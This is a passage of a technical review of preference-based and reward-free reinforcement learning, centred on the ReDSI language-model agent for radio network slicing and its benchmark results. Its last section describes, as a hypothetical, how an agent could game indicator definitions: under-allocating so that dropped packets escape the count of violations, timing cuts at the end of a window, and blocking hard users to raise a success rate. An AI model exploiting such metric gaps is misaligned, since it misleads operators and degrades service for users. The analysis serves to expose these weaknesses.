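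*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares whole trajectories by how likely the policy is to choose all the actions in each. If $L(\tau)$ is the sum of the logarithms of those action probabilities, the chance of preferring $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$ depends on the gap between the two sums:

$$L(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[L(\tau^+) - L(\tau^-)]\big)$$

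where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The two trajectories can start anywhere. But each comparison pushes up every action in the preferred trajectory with the same weight, including bad actions in a lucky window, and only many comparisons can separate them.

Verma and colleagues still compare actions at the same state, but they generate one action in each pair. They start with a trained policy and two sets of recordings, one safe and one unsafe. At each state in a safe recording, they treat the recorded action as preferred and an action drawn from the current policy as rejected. In unsafe recordings, they do the reverse. These labels are sometimes wrong, so the policy also trains to imitate the safe recordings. On 12 simulated control tasks, the method reduced safety violations and catastrophic failures by 60–92% while keeping the original performance. In these tests, they used a numerical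 cost limit to sort the recordings into safe and unsafe, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human judgements.

Zhang and Ying's algorithm trains a policy from comparisons without using the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions several times, and asks a judge which batch of trajectories is better. It repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. If the new version wins, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. The judge only needs to pick the better batch more than half the time, and more often as the difference in quality grows.

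Their proof that the algorithm converges covers random systems, and a trajectory's quality need not be a sum of step rewards. The algorithm could therefore apply to a percentile or a success rate. However, each small policy update needs many new runs, some with a randomly altered controller, which few operators would allow on a live network.

### Good and bad labels without pairs

Operators often judge windows one at a time rather than in pairs, for example by whether each window met its service agreement. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced for language models in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), needs only a good or bad label for each example. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

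KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, $\rho = \log(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$, and gives each example a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the example is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

Training maximizes the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own outputs. If training makes a good example more likely through a crude change to the whole policy, $z_0$ rises too and the value barely improves, so the policy has to learn what sets the good examples apart.

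In tests on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even when its data came from splitting DPO's pairs into separate good and bad examples. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With another model, KTO beat DPO trained on all the pairs, even after the researchers discarded 90% of KTO's good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. The researchers recommend KTO when labels are naturally good or bad, and DPO when the data are pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

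KTO assumes that good and bad mean the same thing across examples, whereas DPO only needs a ranking of two examples. To use an indicator with KTO, an operator has to pick a threshold, for example by labelling windows with a success rate above 99% as good. A label for a whole window also doesn't identify which actions led to it. Li and colleagues' slicing controller uses KTO, but a language model labels each action.

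The log-ratio is an implicit reward here too. Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed experimentally that labels can be used directly as rewards. They gave good answers a reward of +1 and bad answers −1, then trained on these rewards with a simplified version of PPO. This method performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings.

KTO's published tests are on text, but a related method works for control. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) train a policy to make good examples more likely and bad ones less likely, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The method can learn from bad examples alone, which could help an operator who only has records of faults, but learning this way fails without the penalty. In their control experiments, they judged actions using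 learned estimates of the return, so which actions counted as good still depended on a reward.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

All the methods so far, including the majority vote, assume that each window has a hidden score that explains the comparisons. Sometimes no such score exists. Suppose an operator compares windows on three indicators and prefers whichever is better on at least two:

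| Window | Efficiency (bit/s/Hz) | Violations | Reallocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |

A beats C on efficiency and violations, C beats B on efficiency and reallocations, and B beats A on violations and reallocations. No score can put A above C, C above B and B above A. These comparisons violate transitivity, one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues showed a reward requires. Majority votes can form the same kind of cycle, even if each voter's ranking is consistent.

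Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, replace the reward with a preference margin $M(z, z')$, which measures how strongly the operator prefers $z$ to $z'$. Here $z$ and $z'$ are single state-action pairs rather than windows. The only requirement is that $M(z,z') = -M(z',z)$. An ordinary reward is the special case $M(z,z') = r(z) - r(z')$, which is possible only if margins add up, so that

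$$M(z, z'') = M(z, z') + M(z', z'')$$

When preferences form a circle, there may be no action that beats all the others, so "best" needs a new meaning. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy beats it on average, with the margin measured between random moments from each policy's long-run behaviour. An optimal policy may mix its choices, as in rock-paper-scissors. If an agent could freely choose between A, B and C and the margins were equal, it would produce each a third of the time. The team proved that, under a standard condition on how the system moves between states, some optimal policy needs only the current state. They also proved that an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, as with ordinary rewards.

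Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) is a proposed method for larger problems. The agent runs its current policy and collects a sample of what it did. For each state-action pair, HPI averages the margin against that sample, which shows whether the pair is better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Training then treats this average like a reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, the average changes as the agent improves, because the sample comes from the current policy.

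The researchers compared HPI and a variant, HPI-Clip, with an earlier method called SPPO on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps. In 11 of them, the margin was the difference in the task's usual reward. The other two used circular preferences that no reward can represent. In one, the preferences for a walking robot cycled among height, speed and stability, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. In the other, the preferences for a robot arm favoured positions further anticlockwise, so the best policy traces a circle.

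The researchers measured how well each agent did over the whole of training, with ten repeats per task. They first gave the agents the true margins. They then replaced these with models fitted to 100,000 comparisons, using the procedure of Christiano and colleagues. On the 11 ordinary tasks, the number of clear differences from SPPO was:

| Method | True margins: better / worse | Learned margins: better / worse |
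|---|---|---|
| HPI | 6 / 1 | 8 / 1 |
| HPI-Clip | 7 / 1 | 7 / 1 |

On the two circular tasks, both methods clearly beat SPPO with true and with learned margins. The test with learned margins was fairly generous, because the comparisons came from agents already trained on the true margins. An operator starting from nothing would have no recordings of such good behaviour.

SPPO receives one preference for a whole run, so it averages the margins over all the steps. In experiments that varied the number of steps averaged, longer stretches gave worse results in most tasks. Comparing whole windows may be easier for people, but the agent learns faster from comparisons of single steps.

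### Ordering the frames inside a window

Comparisons can also take place within a window. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trains agents from expert videos, on the idea that an agent is making progress if someone could put shuffled frames of its recent behaviour back in order.

They first train a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on clips from the videos. The first frame stays in place and the rest are shuffled, and the model has to rank them from earliest to latest. Shuffling stops the model from simply ranking the frames in the order it receives them. The researchers measure the agreement with the true order by Spearman's rank correlation:

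$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of frames and $d_i$ is the difference between frame $i$'s predicted and true positions. For five frames in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1.

The model then stays fixed while the agent learns. Every 15 steps, the model ranks the frames from those steps in two different shuffles, and the average correlation is the agent's reward. In the puzzle game Catrap, a character heading for the exit earned 0.77, while one that moved back and forth earned −0.04.

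The researchers tested the method on three Catrap levels and the opening of the game Kirby. They compared it with Rank2Reward, an earlier method that also learns from the order of video frames, and with a reward given only for finishing the level. The average success rates were:

| Training signal | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
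| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | – |
| Reward for finishing | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

The results varied a lot across the five repeats, especially on the harder levels. Frame order worked better than the sparse reward as a training signal in Catrap, but worse in Kirby. Even a ranking model trained on videos of robot arms worked in Catrap, with success rates of 100%, 87% and 53%. But in robot tasks that need a lot of exploration, the model sometimes scored plausible but unsuccessful movements highly.

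The reward signal depends on the length of the window. Maksyuta and colleagues spliced together forward and reversed pieces of expert video, so that the recording went back and forth with no overall progress. With one-second windows, the total reward still kept rising because each short piece looked like progress. With windows of about three to five seconds, the total levelled off or fell, and with longer windows the signal faded towards zero.

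Maksyuta and colleagues call this "reward-free" because the game supplies no reward and nobody writes a formula for success at the task. They also describe the correlation as the agent's only reward, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises. That reward comes from the expert videos and from the assumption that doing a task well means getting visibly further through it. The assumption suits a puzzle with an exit, but a well-run network looks much the same at the end of a window as at the start. A bandwidth controller that did everything right could therefore earn a correlation of about zero.

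## How does a language-model agent train itself from the record of a window?

KTO can train a policy from good and bad labels, but no operator has time to label decisions that a controller makes ten times a second. In *Reflection-Driven Self-Improving Language Model Agents for Adaptive RAN Slicing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Exeter and British Telecom used a large language model to label them instead. The paper is an October 2026 revision of the March paper that defined the three slicing indicators (efficiency, violations and reallocations), and it renames the system ReDSI (Reflection-Driven Self-Improvement).

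ReDSI contains two language models. The Actor, Qwen3-4B, is a small model with about 4 billion parameters that controls the network. The Reflector, DeepSeek-R1, is a much larger model that reads the record after a run and grades each of the Actor's decisions. Training then adjusts the Actor, but not the Reflector, to make highly graded decisions more likely.

### Acting and keeping a record

The Actor decides how many resource blocks each slice gets. A resource block is a narrow band of frequencies for a short time, the unit in which a base station hands out radio capacity. At each step, the Actor's prompt contains a short history of recent steps and five numbers for the current state:

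$$s_t = [a_{t-1},\; SE_t,\; \mu_t,\; \delta_t,\; \epsilon_t]$$

The Actor receives a prompt containing the slice's current number of blocks, its spectrum efficiency, the traffic arrival rate, queue growth and the amount of dropped data. It writes a comment on how recent steps went, a new number of blocks and a brief analysis of that choice. The network applies the new number and returns the measurements for the step. ReDSI stores the prompt, the Actor's full output and the measurements.

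Suppose a slice holds six blocks, each 0.18 MHz wide, and its packets have to arrive within 10 milliseconds. The radio link carries at most 6 bits per second per hertz, so six blocks can carry 6.5 Mbit/s and four can carry 4.3 Mbit/s. At step 120 of this invented run, traffic is light and the Actor cuts the slice to four blocks, but then two more phones start sending data.

| Step | Blocks | Arriving traffic (Mbit/s) | Efficiency (bit/s/Hz) | Late packets | Reallocation |
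|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | no | no |
| 120 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | no | yes |
| 121 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | yes | no |
| 122 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | yes | no |
| 123 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | yes | yes |
| 124 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | no | no |

The cut led to three violations and two reallocations, although it looks like a good decision if judged by step 120 alone. In that step, efficiency rose from 3.7 to 5.6 and no packet was late. From step 121, the slice received 0.7 Mbit/s more than it could send. By the end of that 0.1-second step, a new packet had to wait about 16 milliseconds in the queue. The Actor returned to six blocks at step 123, but packets from the backlog were still late.

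### Judging with hindsight

At each step, the Actor writes a comment that can draw only on what has happened so far. The comment goes into the history for later prompts, which helps the Actor adapt during the run but doesn't change its parameters. After the run, the Reflector reads the record of all 300 steps, labels each decision True or False, and proposes a replacement for each one it marks False. Several copies of the Reflector can work on different steps at once, each reading the full record.

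In the example, the Reflector can connect the late packets at steps 121 to 123 with the cut at step 120. It marks the cut False and proposes six blocks instead. This is a form of credit assignment based on reading one record, whereas the statistical methods compare many windows.

Li and colleagues modelled this arrangement on actor-critic methods such as PPO, in which the critic's predictions show the actor which actions did better than expected. Their formula for the analogy assigns every step a hidden reward, which stands for the Reflector's unstated preferences between efficiency, service quality and stability. The Reflector proposes the action with the highest expected discounted total of that reward from the current step to the end of the run, given the full record. In the March version, they presented the formula as a formalisation of what the Reflector does. In the revision, they call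 it a conceptual analogy and state that the Reflector carries out no such calculation. DeepSeek-R1 reads the record and suggests an action that looks better. The slice never held six blocks at step 120, so the suggestion depends on a guess about what would have happened if it had, and the guess may be wrong.

### From labels to a new Actor

The labelled decisions give ReDSI one bad example to train on for step 120, but no good one. The second stage, which Li and colleagues call Refine-from-Reflection, therefore searches the Actor's own outputs for good examples.

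For every decision marked False, the system gives the Actor the original prompt again and samples several new outputs. It extracts the number of blocks from each output and compares it with the Reflector's proposal. Outputs that match exactly become good examples, and the rest become bad ones. This doesn't involve the network, so it requires no further steps in the simulator.

Suppose the system samples four outputs for step 120, and they choose 4, 5, 4 and 6 blocks. The last becomes a good example and the other three become bad ones. Five blocks could have carried 5.4 Mbit/s, enough for all the traffic, but the output that chose five gets the same label as the two that repeated the mistake of choosing four. Exact matching is simple and needs no measure of distance between actions, but it labels near misses as bad, which matters more when there are many possible allocations.

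The good examples in the training data are the Actor's own samples that match the Reflector's proposal, never the proposal itself. They are therefore in the Actor's style, with a comment and an analysis that lead to the chosen number. If no sample matches, the Actor learns only what to avoid at that step.

The new outputs join the 300 original decisions in one dataset. Say the Reflector marked 270 decisions good and 30 bad, and 20 of the 120 new outputs matched. The dataset then has 290 good examples and 130 bad ones. ReDSI weights the two kinds by

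$$\lambda_+ = \frac{\max(N_+, N_-)}{N_+}, \qquad \lambda_- = \frac{\max(N_+, N_-)}{N_-}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. Here $\lambda_+ = 1$ and $\lambda_- = 290/130$, or about 2.2, so that both kinds carry the same total weight. KTO then adjusts the Actor. It treats each output as a whole, so the output that chose six blocks becomes more likely along with its comment and analysis.

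The cycle of sampling, labelling and training runs six times on the same record. The Reflector's labels and proposals stay fixed, but each round samples from the updated Actor. In the second round, the Actor might choose 6, 4, 6 and 6 in its four outputs for step 120. To prevent overfitting, the March version stops sampling a step in later rounds once the probability of the proposed action passes a threshold. After the sixth round, the Actor should tend to keep its six blocks through a brief lull in traffic.

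Li and colleagues tracked KTO's implicit reward, the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy, for good and bad examples. The gap between the two was widest in the first round, and both values approached zero over the six rounds. They conclude that the Actor had learned nearly all the usable information in the record. In the revised paper, however, each round uses the current Actor as the reference, so a log-ratio near zero shows only that the round hardly changed the Actor. The Actor may have learned all it could, or the remaining examples may have been too weak to change its existing behavior.

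### The simulated network

The team tested ReDSI in ns-3, a simulator that follows individual packets. A base station transmitting at 1 watt serves three slices, and the simulated signal fades as it would for people walking or driving through a city. A standard scheduler divides each slice's blocks among its users, so the agent controls only how many blocks each slice gets.

There are two kinds of traffic. In the first, 20 devices each send 0.5 Mbit/s, and packets must arrive within 10 milliseconds. In the second, four devices each send 2 Mbit/s, with a limit of 50 milliseconds. Every device switches on and off at random, staying in each state for 15 seconds on average. If half the devices are on, the first kind produces 5 Mbit/s and the second produces 4 Mbit/s. The second is much burstier, because one device can raise or lower the total by 2 Mbit/s.

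The agent acts every 100 milliseconds. With 10 of the 20 smaller devices sending, a step carries about 120 packets, and one late packet makes the whole step a violation. A 300-step run lasts 30 seconds, about one on-off cycle for each device, so the record that trains the Actor is a brief sample of the traffic.

The comparison included three reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN learns the value of each action, PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied. All three trained on a handcrafted reward for each slice:

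$$r_t = 5\,SE_t + 5\,(1 - c_t) - 100\,v_t$$

As before, $c_t$ marks reallocations and $v_t$ marks violations. The agent earns 5 points for leaving the allocation unchanged and loses 100 for a violation. The team calculated this reward for the language-model agents only afterwards, as a summary score.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed the other language-model agent, *Reflexion*, for tasks such as household errands in a text-based world. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores each attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score and the record into written advice. The advice goes into the prompt for the next attempt, and the model's parameters never change. The agent keeps only the last one to three pieces of advice so that they fit in the prompt.

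In the original tests, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated attempts. For these tasks, its evaluator was a handwritten rule that triggered reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took over 30 actions. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, the written advice added 8 percentage points beyond what a plain record of the last attempt achieved alone.

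For the slicing test, Li and colleagues used the same models in Reflexion as in ReDSI, with Qwen3-4B as the Actor and DeepSeek-R1 for evaluation and advice. Any difference in results between the two methods should therefore come from how they learn.

### Results

The team ran each reinforcement learning method with 10 random seeds and each language-model method with five. The language-model agents adapted on a single 300-step run, against 480,000 steps for each of the others. The averages and standard deviations over 300-step test runs were:

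| Method | Efficiency (bit/s/Hz) | Reallocations | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDSI | 5.35 ± 0.07 | 21.1 ± 6.6 | 8.6 ± 3.8 | 25,702 |
| Reflexion | 5.29 ± 0.04 | 29.5 ± 9.3 | 8.6 ± 5.3 | 25,315 |
| DQN | 5.21 ± 0.26 | 46.2 ± 9.6 | 15.9 ± 4.3 | 22,519 |
| PPO | 3.58 ± 0.09 | 119.6 ± 21.1 | 1.1 ± 1.0 | 18,532 |
| SAC | 5.74 ± 0.09 | 44.8 ± 16.2 | 60.0 ± 19.9 | 11,704 |

The return is the sum of the reward over 300 steps and three slices. It is consistent with the other columns if the reallocations and violations are averages per slice.

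SAC kept allocations tight, which gave it the highest efficiency but a violation in one step out of five. PPO kept so much spare capacity that packets were almost never late, but its efficiency was low and it still changed the allocation in 40% of steps. DQN came closer to balancing efficiency and violations, but ReDSI did clearly better than it on reallocations and violations.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that competing goals are hard to compress into one handcrafted number, but the returns suggest another explanation. ReDSI scored highest on the handcrafted reward without training on it, so that reward does favour balanced behaviour, and the agents that trained on it failed to find that behaviour. Their algorithms or settings may have been the cause. They may also have had less information, since ReDSI's Actor reads a history of recent steps as well as the five numbers of the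 current state. The state includes the queue's growth but not its length, and a packet's delay depends on the length. An agent with a history can add up the recent growth to estimate how the length has changed.

### How much did the training add?

ReDSI's margin over Reflexion is much smaller. The returns differ by 1.5%, and the violations are practically equal. The largest relative difference is in reallocations, of which ReDSI made 28.4% fewer. With five seeds per method and large standard deviations, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in seven if the two methods were equally good. The gap in reallocations also has little effect on the return. It accounts for only about 125 of the roughly 390 points between the two methods, while the difference of 0.055 in efficiency accounts for about 250.

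The test also gave Reflexion only one run to learn from, whereas its success on household tasks built up over as many as 12 attempts. The test fairly compares what each method learns from the same data, but it doesn't show which would perform better after ten runs.

Comparing the Actor before and after the six rounds gives more direct evidence of learning. Afterward, the Actor made about 33% fewer reallocations, its violations became more stable, and its efficiency rose slightly. The comparison does not separate the effect of the Reflector's labels from that of the extra sampled outputs, so it can't show whether the sampling stage is worthwhile.

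If self-training cut reallocations by one-third to 21, the untrained Actor made about 31, far fewer than DQN's 46 and close to Reflexion's 29. Its efficiency was also only slightly lower, so Qwen3-4B may have outperformed the reinforcement learning agents before it learned anything from this network. Li and colleagues similarly attribute Reflexion's performance mainly to Qwen3-4B's reasoning ability. If so, most of ReDSI's lead over DQN, PPO and SAC comes from the abilities Qwen3-4B already had, and self-training accounts for a further drop in reallocations.

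### What changed between the versions

PPO's results differ between the two versions of the paper, while those of the other four methods stay the same apart from rounding:

| PPO | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (bit/s/Hz) | 3.587 | 3.58 |
| Reallocations | 51.4 | 119.6 |
| Violations | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Return | 19,277 | 18,532 |

In the March version, ReDSI made 59% fewer reallocations than PPO, and with the new figure it makes 82% fewer. The five methods rank in the same order by return in both versions. But PPO's reallocation count more than doubled between versions, which suggests that its result depends heavily on how the team trained it or which runs they used, and is therefore a weak basis for judging reinforcement learning in general.

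The revision also adds the standard deviations needed to judge how uncertain the lead over Reflexion is. It replaces the March version's penalty for changing the allocation with a bonus for leaving it unchanged. With equal weights, this adds the same amount to every agent's return, so the best policy stays the same. The revision also changes the definition of a violation, which now covers packets that never arrive.

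### Too slow for its own control loop

In the March version, the team names slow language-model inference as an obstacle to real-time deployment. The Actor has to write a comment, a number and an analysis every 100 milliseconds, and a live network, unlike a simulator, can't pause while the model writes.

*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, measured how long such models take. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of the same size as the Actor, needed a median of about 0.41 seconds to write a short network policy on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is more than four of ReDSI's steps, even though the model wrote no reasoning. It would still fit the slower end of the "near-real-time" loop in open radio networks, which runs at intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

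The Sydney team also tested whether a language model should make such frequent decisions. In one setup, the model set the priority of each class of traffic in every cell once a second. In the other, it interpreted the operator's request once, and a simple numerical rule then raised a class's priority whenever that class missed its target. Having the language model set priorities every second did not clearly reduce violations of the service agreement, and in five of 28 comparisons it clearly increased them. Unlike ReDSI's Actor, these models had not trained on their own records, so the result gives ReDSI a baseline to beat but isn't evidence against it. A rule of this kind would make a useful sixth row in the results table.

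Good measurements of speed are rare in this field. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 groups of papers on network systems that interpret requests or make decisions of this kind. Fifty claimed that their system fits a control loop or a time limit, but only four backed this with matching measurements. Timing one request at a time can mislead. In one of the review's tests, every decision met a 10-second limit when requests were sent one at a time, but none did when about five requests arrived each second and had to queue.

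### Other network agents that reflect

Li and colleagues suggest training a small, fast model to imitate the slow one. *Optimization-as-a-Service via Multi-Agent Large Language Model for Radio Access Networks* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a different kind of reflection. GPT-4o sets the weights on throughput, fairness, number of users, delay and energy, and a solver then finds the best block allocation for those weights. A reflecting agent checks the result against the service requirements and adjusts the weights until the result meets them, which takes about 15 rounds with 300 users.

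You et al. ran this loop in advance on many network states and trained a small model to predict the final weights in one step. The small model takes about 0.2 seconds, still twice as long as a ReDSI step. Unlike ReDSI, the system keeps an explicit formula for the objective, so an operator can read the weights. The weight on throughput was about 0.45 with 10 users and 0.87 with 190.

The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) recommends that language models plan over seconds or minutes while lighter policies act within milliseconds. In *Agentic AI-RAN*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested such a system. Their language model reviews the network at intervals of minutes, sets each slice's budget and decides which controllers should be active. Reinforcement learning controllers make the faster decisions.

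In a simulation with 12 cells and 20 devices, adding the language model cut radio resource use by an average of 8.8% across three slices. In the slice for urgent traffic, the 99th-percentile packet delay fell from 9.5 to 7.8 milliseconds. The fast controllers were the same with and without the language model, so the gain came from the coordination. But those controllers still train on rewards, so this design solves the speed problem by keeping the handcrafted reward that ReDSI was designed to remove.

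The system by He and colleagues also rejects budgets that break fixed limits, tests actions in a simulated copy of the network and reverses changes that go wrong. In December 2025, other researchers described agents that build the whole loop around a simulated test. A solver proposes a setting, a simulator measures the result, and a language model diagnoses the problem and changes the constraints for the next attempt. If the indicators get worse, the system returns to the last setting that worked.

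Those agents keep their lessons in a written memory, as Reflexion does, whereas ReDSI stores them in the Actor's parameters, so its prompts don't keep growing. However, those agents have a measured result for every lesson. ReDSI could do the same by rerunning the simulator from step 120 with six blocks before it labels that choice good. Each check would take extra simulator steps, and on a live network, where nobody can replay the same traffic, it would need an accurate simulation of the network.

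## Where does the objective go when the reward is removed, and can an agent exploit it?

ReDSI trains without a reward formula, but its Reflector still has to weigh a more efficient allocation against three late steps. Any method that ranks one action, window or policy above another makes trade-offs like this. Engineers who remove the reward still make them when they choose the indicators, the thresholds and windows that define those indicators, the goal vector or prompt wording, and the score used to select the best agent.

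### Where the choices end up

Suppose two controllers each have ten violations (steps with late packets) over ten windows. Controller A has one in every window, and controller B has all ten in a single window. If the operator counts violations, the controllers are equal. If the operator counts windows without a violation, B scores nine and A scores zero. If the operator then merges the ten windows into one, both score zero. The same network behavior can therefore make the controllers look equal or very different, depending on the window length and what the operator counts.

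Thresholds work the same way. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, a packet that takes 11 milliseconds counts the same as one that takes 500. That suits a service that can't use late data, but not one that gets gradually worse with delay.

One indicator can contain many of these choices, as a study of advice for small businesses shows. *Observational Policy Ranking for SMB Financial Guidance from Multi-Action Accounting Logs* (Harsola, Subrahmaniam and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that recommend one of 34 changes to a firm, such as cancelling subscriptions or spending more on advertising. The study used 85,078 monthly records from 7,505 firms and trained separate policies for revenue, gross profit and the quick ratio, which compares a firm's liquid assets with its short-term debts.

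The score was the relative change in the indicator between the 11 months before the change and the 11 months after it. The team left out the month of the change, removed records with unstable denominators, and capped extreme results at the 5th and 95th percentiles. These precautions are statistically sensible, but they also affect what counts as good advice. A loss that falls entirely in the month of the change never counts, and a change that multiplies one firm's profit gets no more credit than one that reaches the 95th percentile.

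A different method scored highest on each of the three indicators. On revenue and gross profit, the top two methods' scores were statistically indistinguishable, yet the methods gave the same recommendation in only 13–14% of cases. The advice an owner received would therefore depend heavily on which method was used, and the scores gave no sound basis for choosing between them.

An indicator left out of the objective has a weight of zero. In *KISS* (2026), radio devices learn to share a wireless channel, and part of their reward encourages them to keep their queues empty. Without that part, throughput in light traffic rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, but a measure of fairness among 40 devices fell from about 0.9 to 0.38, which an operator who tracked only throughput would have missed.

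### Are these choices easier to check?

Moving the objective into indicators can still be worthwhile. Indicators have written definitions and units that engineers, customers and regulators already use, and contracts set targets for them rather than penalty weights. They can also be closer to the real aim than a handcrafted reward. In the Hungry Thirsty study, all participants knew the correct measure of success, but more than half wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong.

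How easy the objective is to inspect depends on what replaces the reward. A goal vector is as explicit as a reward, and the operator can change it without retraining. A prompt is readable, but its effect is hard to predict. In one case, mentioning buses in the prompt caused north-south traffic to receive 58% of the throughput.

Removing the reward made ReDSI's objective harder to inspect, because its trade-offs now depend on DeepSeek-R1's judgements. Li and colleagues did not print the Reflector's prompt in their paper, and even with the prompt, nobody could calculate how many reallocations those judgements would allow to avoid one violation. Under the handcrafted reward for the other agents, the number is exactly 20, because the reward deducts 100 points for a violation and 5 for each reallocation.

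An operator could estimate the missing number by showing the Reflector pairs of invented records in which one has one fewer violation and the other has $n$ fewer reallocations, then raising $n$ until its preference switches. If the switch came at a different $n$ when the records were reworded or reordered, that would show that the Reflector has no stable trade-off.

### Re-weighting the slicing results

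The final score is another place for the objective. ReDSI came first in the slicing experiment on a return that Li and colleagues calculated from fixed weights. For three slices and 300 steps, the return is

$$3\left[\,5 \cdot 300\,\overline{SE} + 5\,(300 - C) - P\,V\,\right], \qquad P = 100$$

where $\overline{SE}$ is the mean efficiency, $C$ the number of reallocations, $V$ the number of violations per slice and $P$ the penalty for a violation. With ReDSI's averages of 5.354, 21.091 and 8.561, the terms in the bracket are 8,031, 1,395 and −856. The total is 25,708, against a published return of 25,702. The formula also reproduces the other methods' returns to within rounding.

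Changing $P$ shows how the ranking depends on it. To the nearest hundred, the returns are:

| Method | P = 5 | P = 100 | P = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDSI | 28,100 | 25,700 | 15,400 |
| Reflexion | 27,800 | 25,300 | 15,000 |
| DQN | 27,100 | 22,500 | 3,400 |
| PPO | 18,800 | 18,500 | 17,200 |
| SAC | 28,800 | 11,700 | −60,300 |

Without the penalty, SAC earns about 473 points more per slice than ReDSI, but it has 51.4 more violations. They tie when the penalty per violation is $P = 473/51.4$, or about 9, and SAC scores higher when $P$ is lower. By the same calculation, PPO, which has very few violations but low efficiency, scores higher than ReDSI when $P$ is above about 420. Reflexion and DQN don't rank first at any value of $P$, because ReDSI has better averages on all three indicators.

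ReDSI's lead is fairly robust. It holds for any operator who would accept between 2 and 84 extra reallocations to avoid one violation. Even if reallocations didn't count at all, ReDSI would still lead for violation penalties from about 11 to about 360. But an operator with a slice for emergency services could reasonably set the penalty above 420 and choose PPO.

The calculation compares five finished agents, not what each method could achieve. DQN, PPO and SAC were trained with a penalty of $P = 100$. A penalty of 5 or 500 would probably change their behaviour and move the crossing points. A different prompt for the Reflector could do the same for ReDSI.

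The reward-trained agents scored lower than ReDSI on the reward they were trained to maximise, so they optimised it poorly. SAC's high violation count does not show that Li and colleagues specified the reward badly, because the reward penalised those violations and SAC scored lowest on it. To show that the reward was badly specified, they would need an agent that scored higher than ReDSI on it but served the operator worse.

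### Gaps in the definitions

An indicator can improve while the service gets worse. The examples below follow from the indicators' definitions, and Li and colleagues don't report any agent behaving this way.

In the March version of the paper, a violation meant that at least one packet received by users missed its quality requirement, so packets that never reached users could not count. In the invented run from the previous section, a slice with four resource blocks could carry 4.3 Mbit/s while 5 Mbit/s came in. Suppose the network discards any packet that has waited too long. The packets that get through are all on time, so the step has no violation and an efficiency of 6.0, although users lose 14% of their data. With six blocks, all the data reaches users on time, but efficiency is only 4.6. The March definition therefore favours giving the slice too few blocks.

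The October revision closes this gap by counting all packets. The violation counts did not change for four of the five methods, so either the simulator already counted lost packets, or lost packets rarely determined whether a violation occurred in these runs.

Both versions keep the rule that a step counts as a violation if any packet fails, so further failures in the same step are not counted. At step 123 of the invented run, the backlog made some packets late even after the Actor returned to six blocks. Under the handcrafted reward, that step scores 29.5 for efficiency, 0 for stability and −100 for the violation, a total of −70.5. Staying at four blocks would have scored 30 + 5 − 100 = −65, however many packets were late. The agent therefore benefits from clearing the backlog only in later steps.

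Steps after the end of a window don't count toward its score. At step 120, the cut from six blocks to four raised efficiency from 3.7 to 5.6, which added 9.5 points but lost the 5-point stability bonus, and packets arrived late in the steps that followed. If the agent made the same cut at step 300, the last step of the window, it would gain a net 4.5 points and the resulting late packets would fall outside the window.

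Ratios have a different weakness, because an agent can raise them by shrinking the denominator. Suppose 900 phones with a good signal try to register and 891 succeed, while 100 phones with a poor signal try and 60 succeed. The overall success rate is 95.1%. If the agent keeps the phones with a poor signal from trying at all, the rate rises to 99%, but 60 fewer phones connect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from networking, in which an agent reduces packet loss by rejecting difficult traffic.

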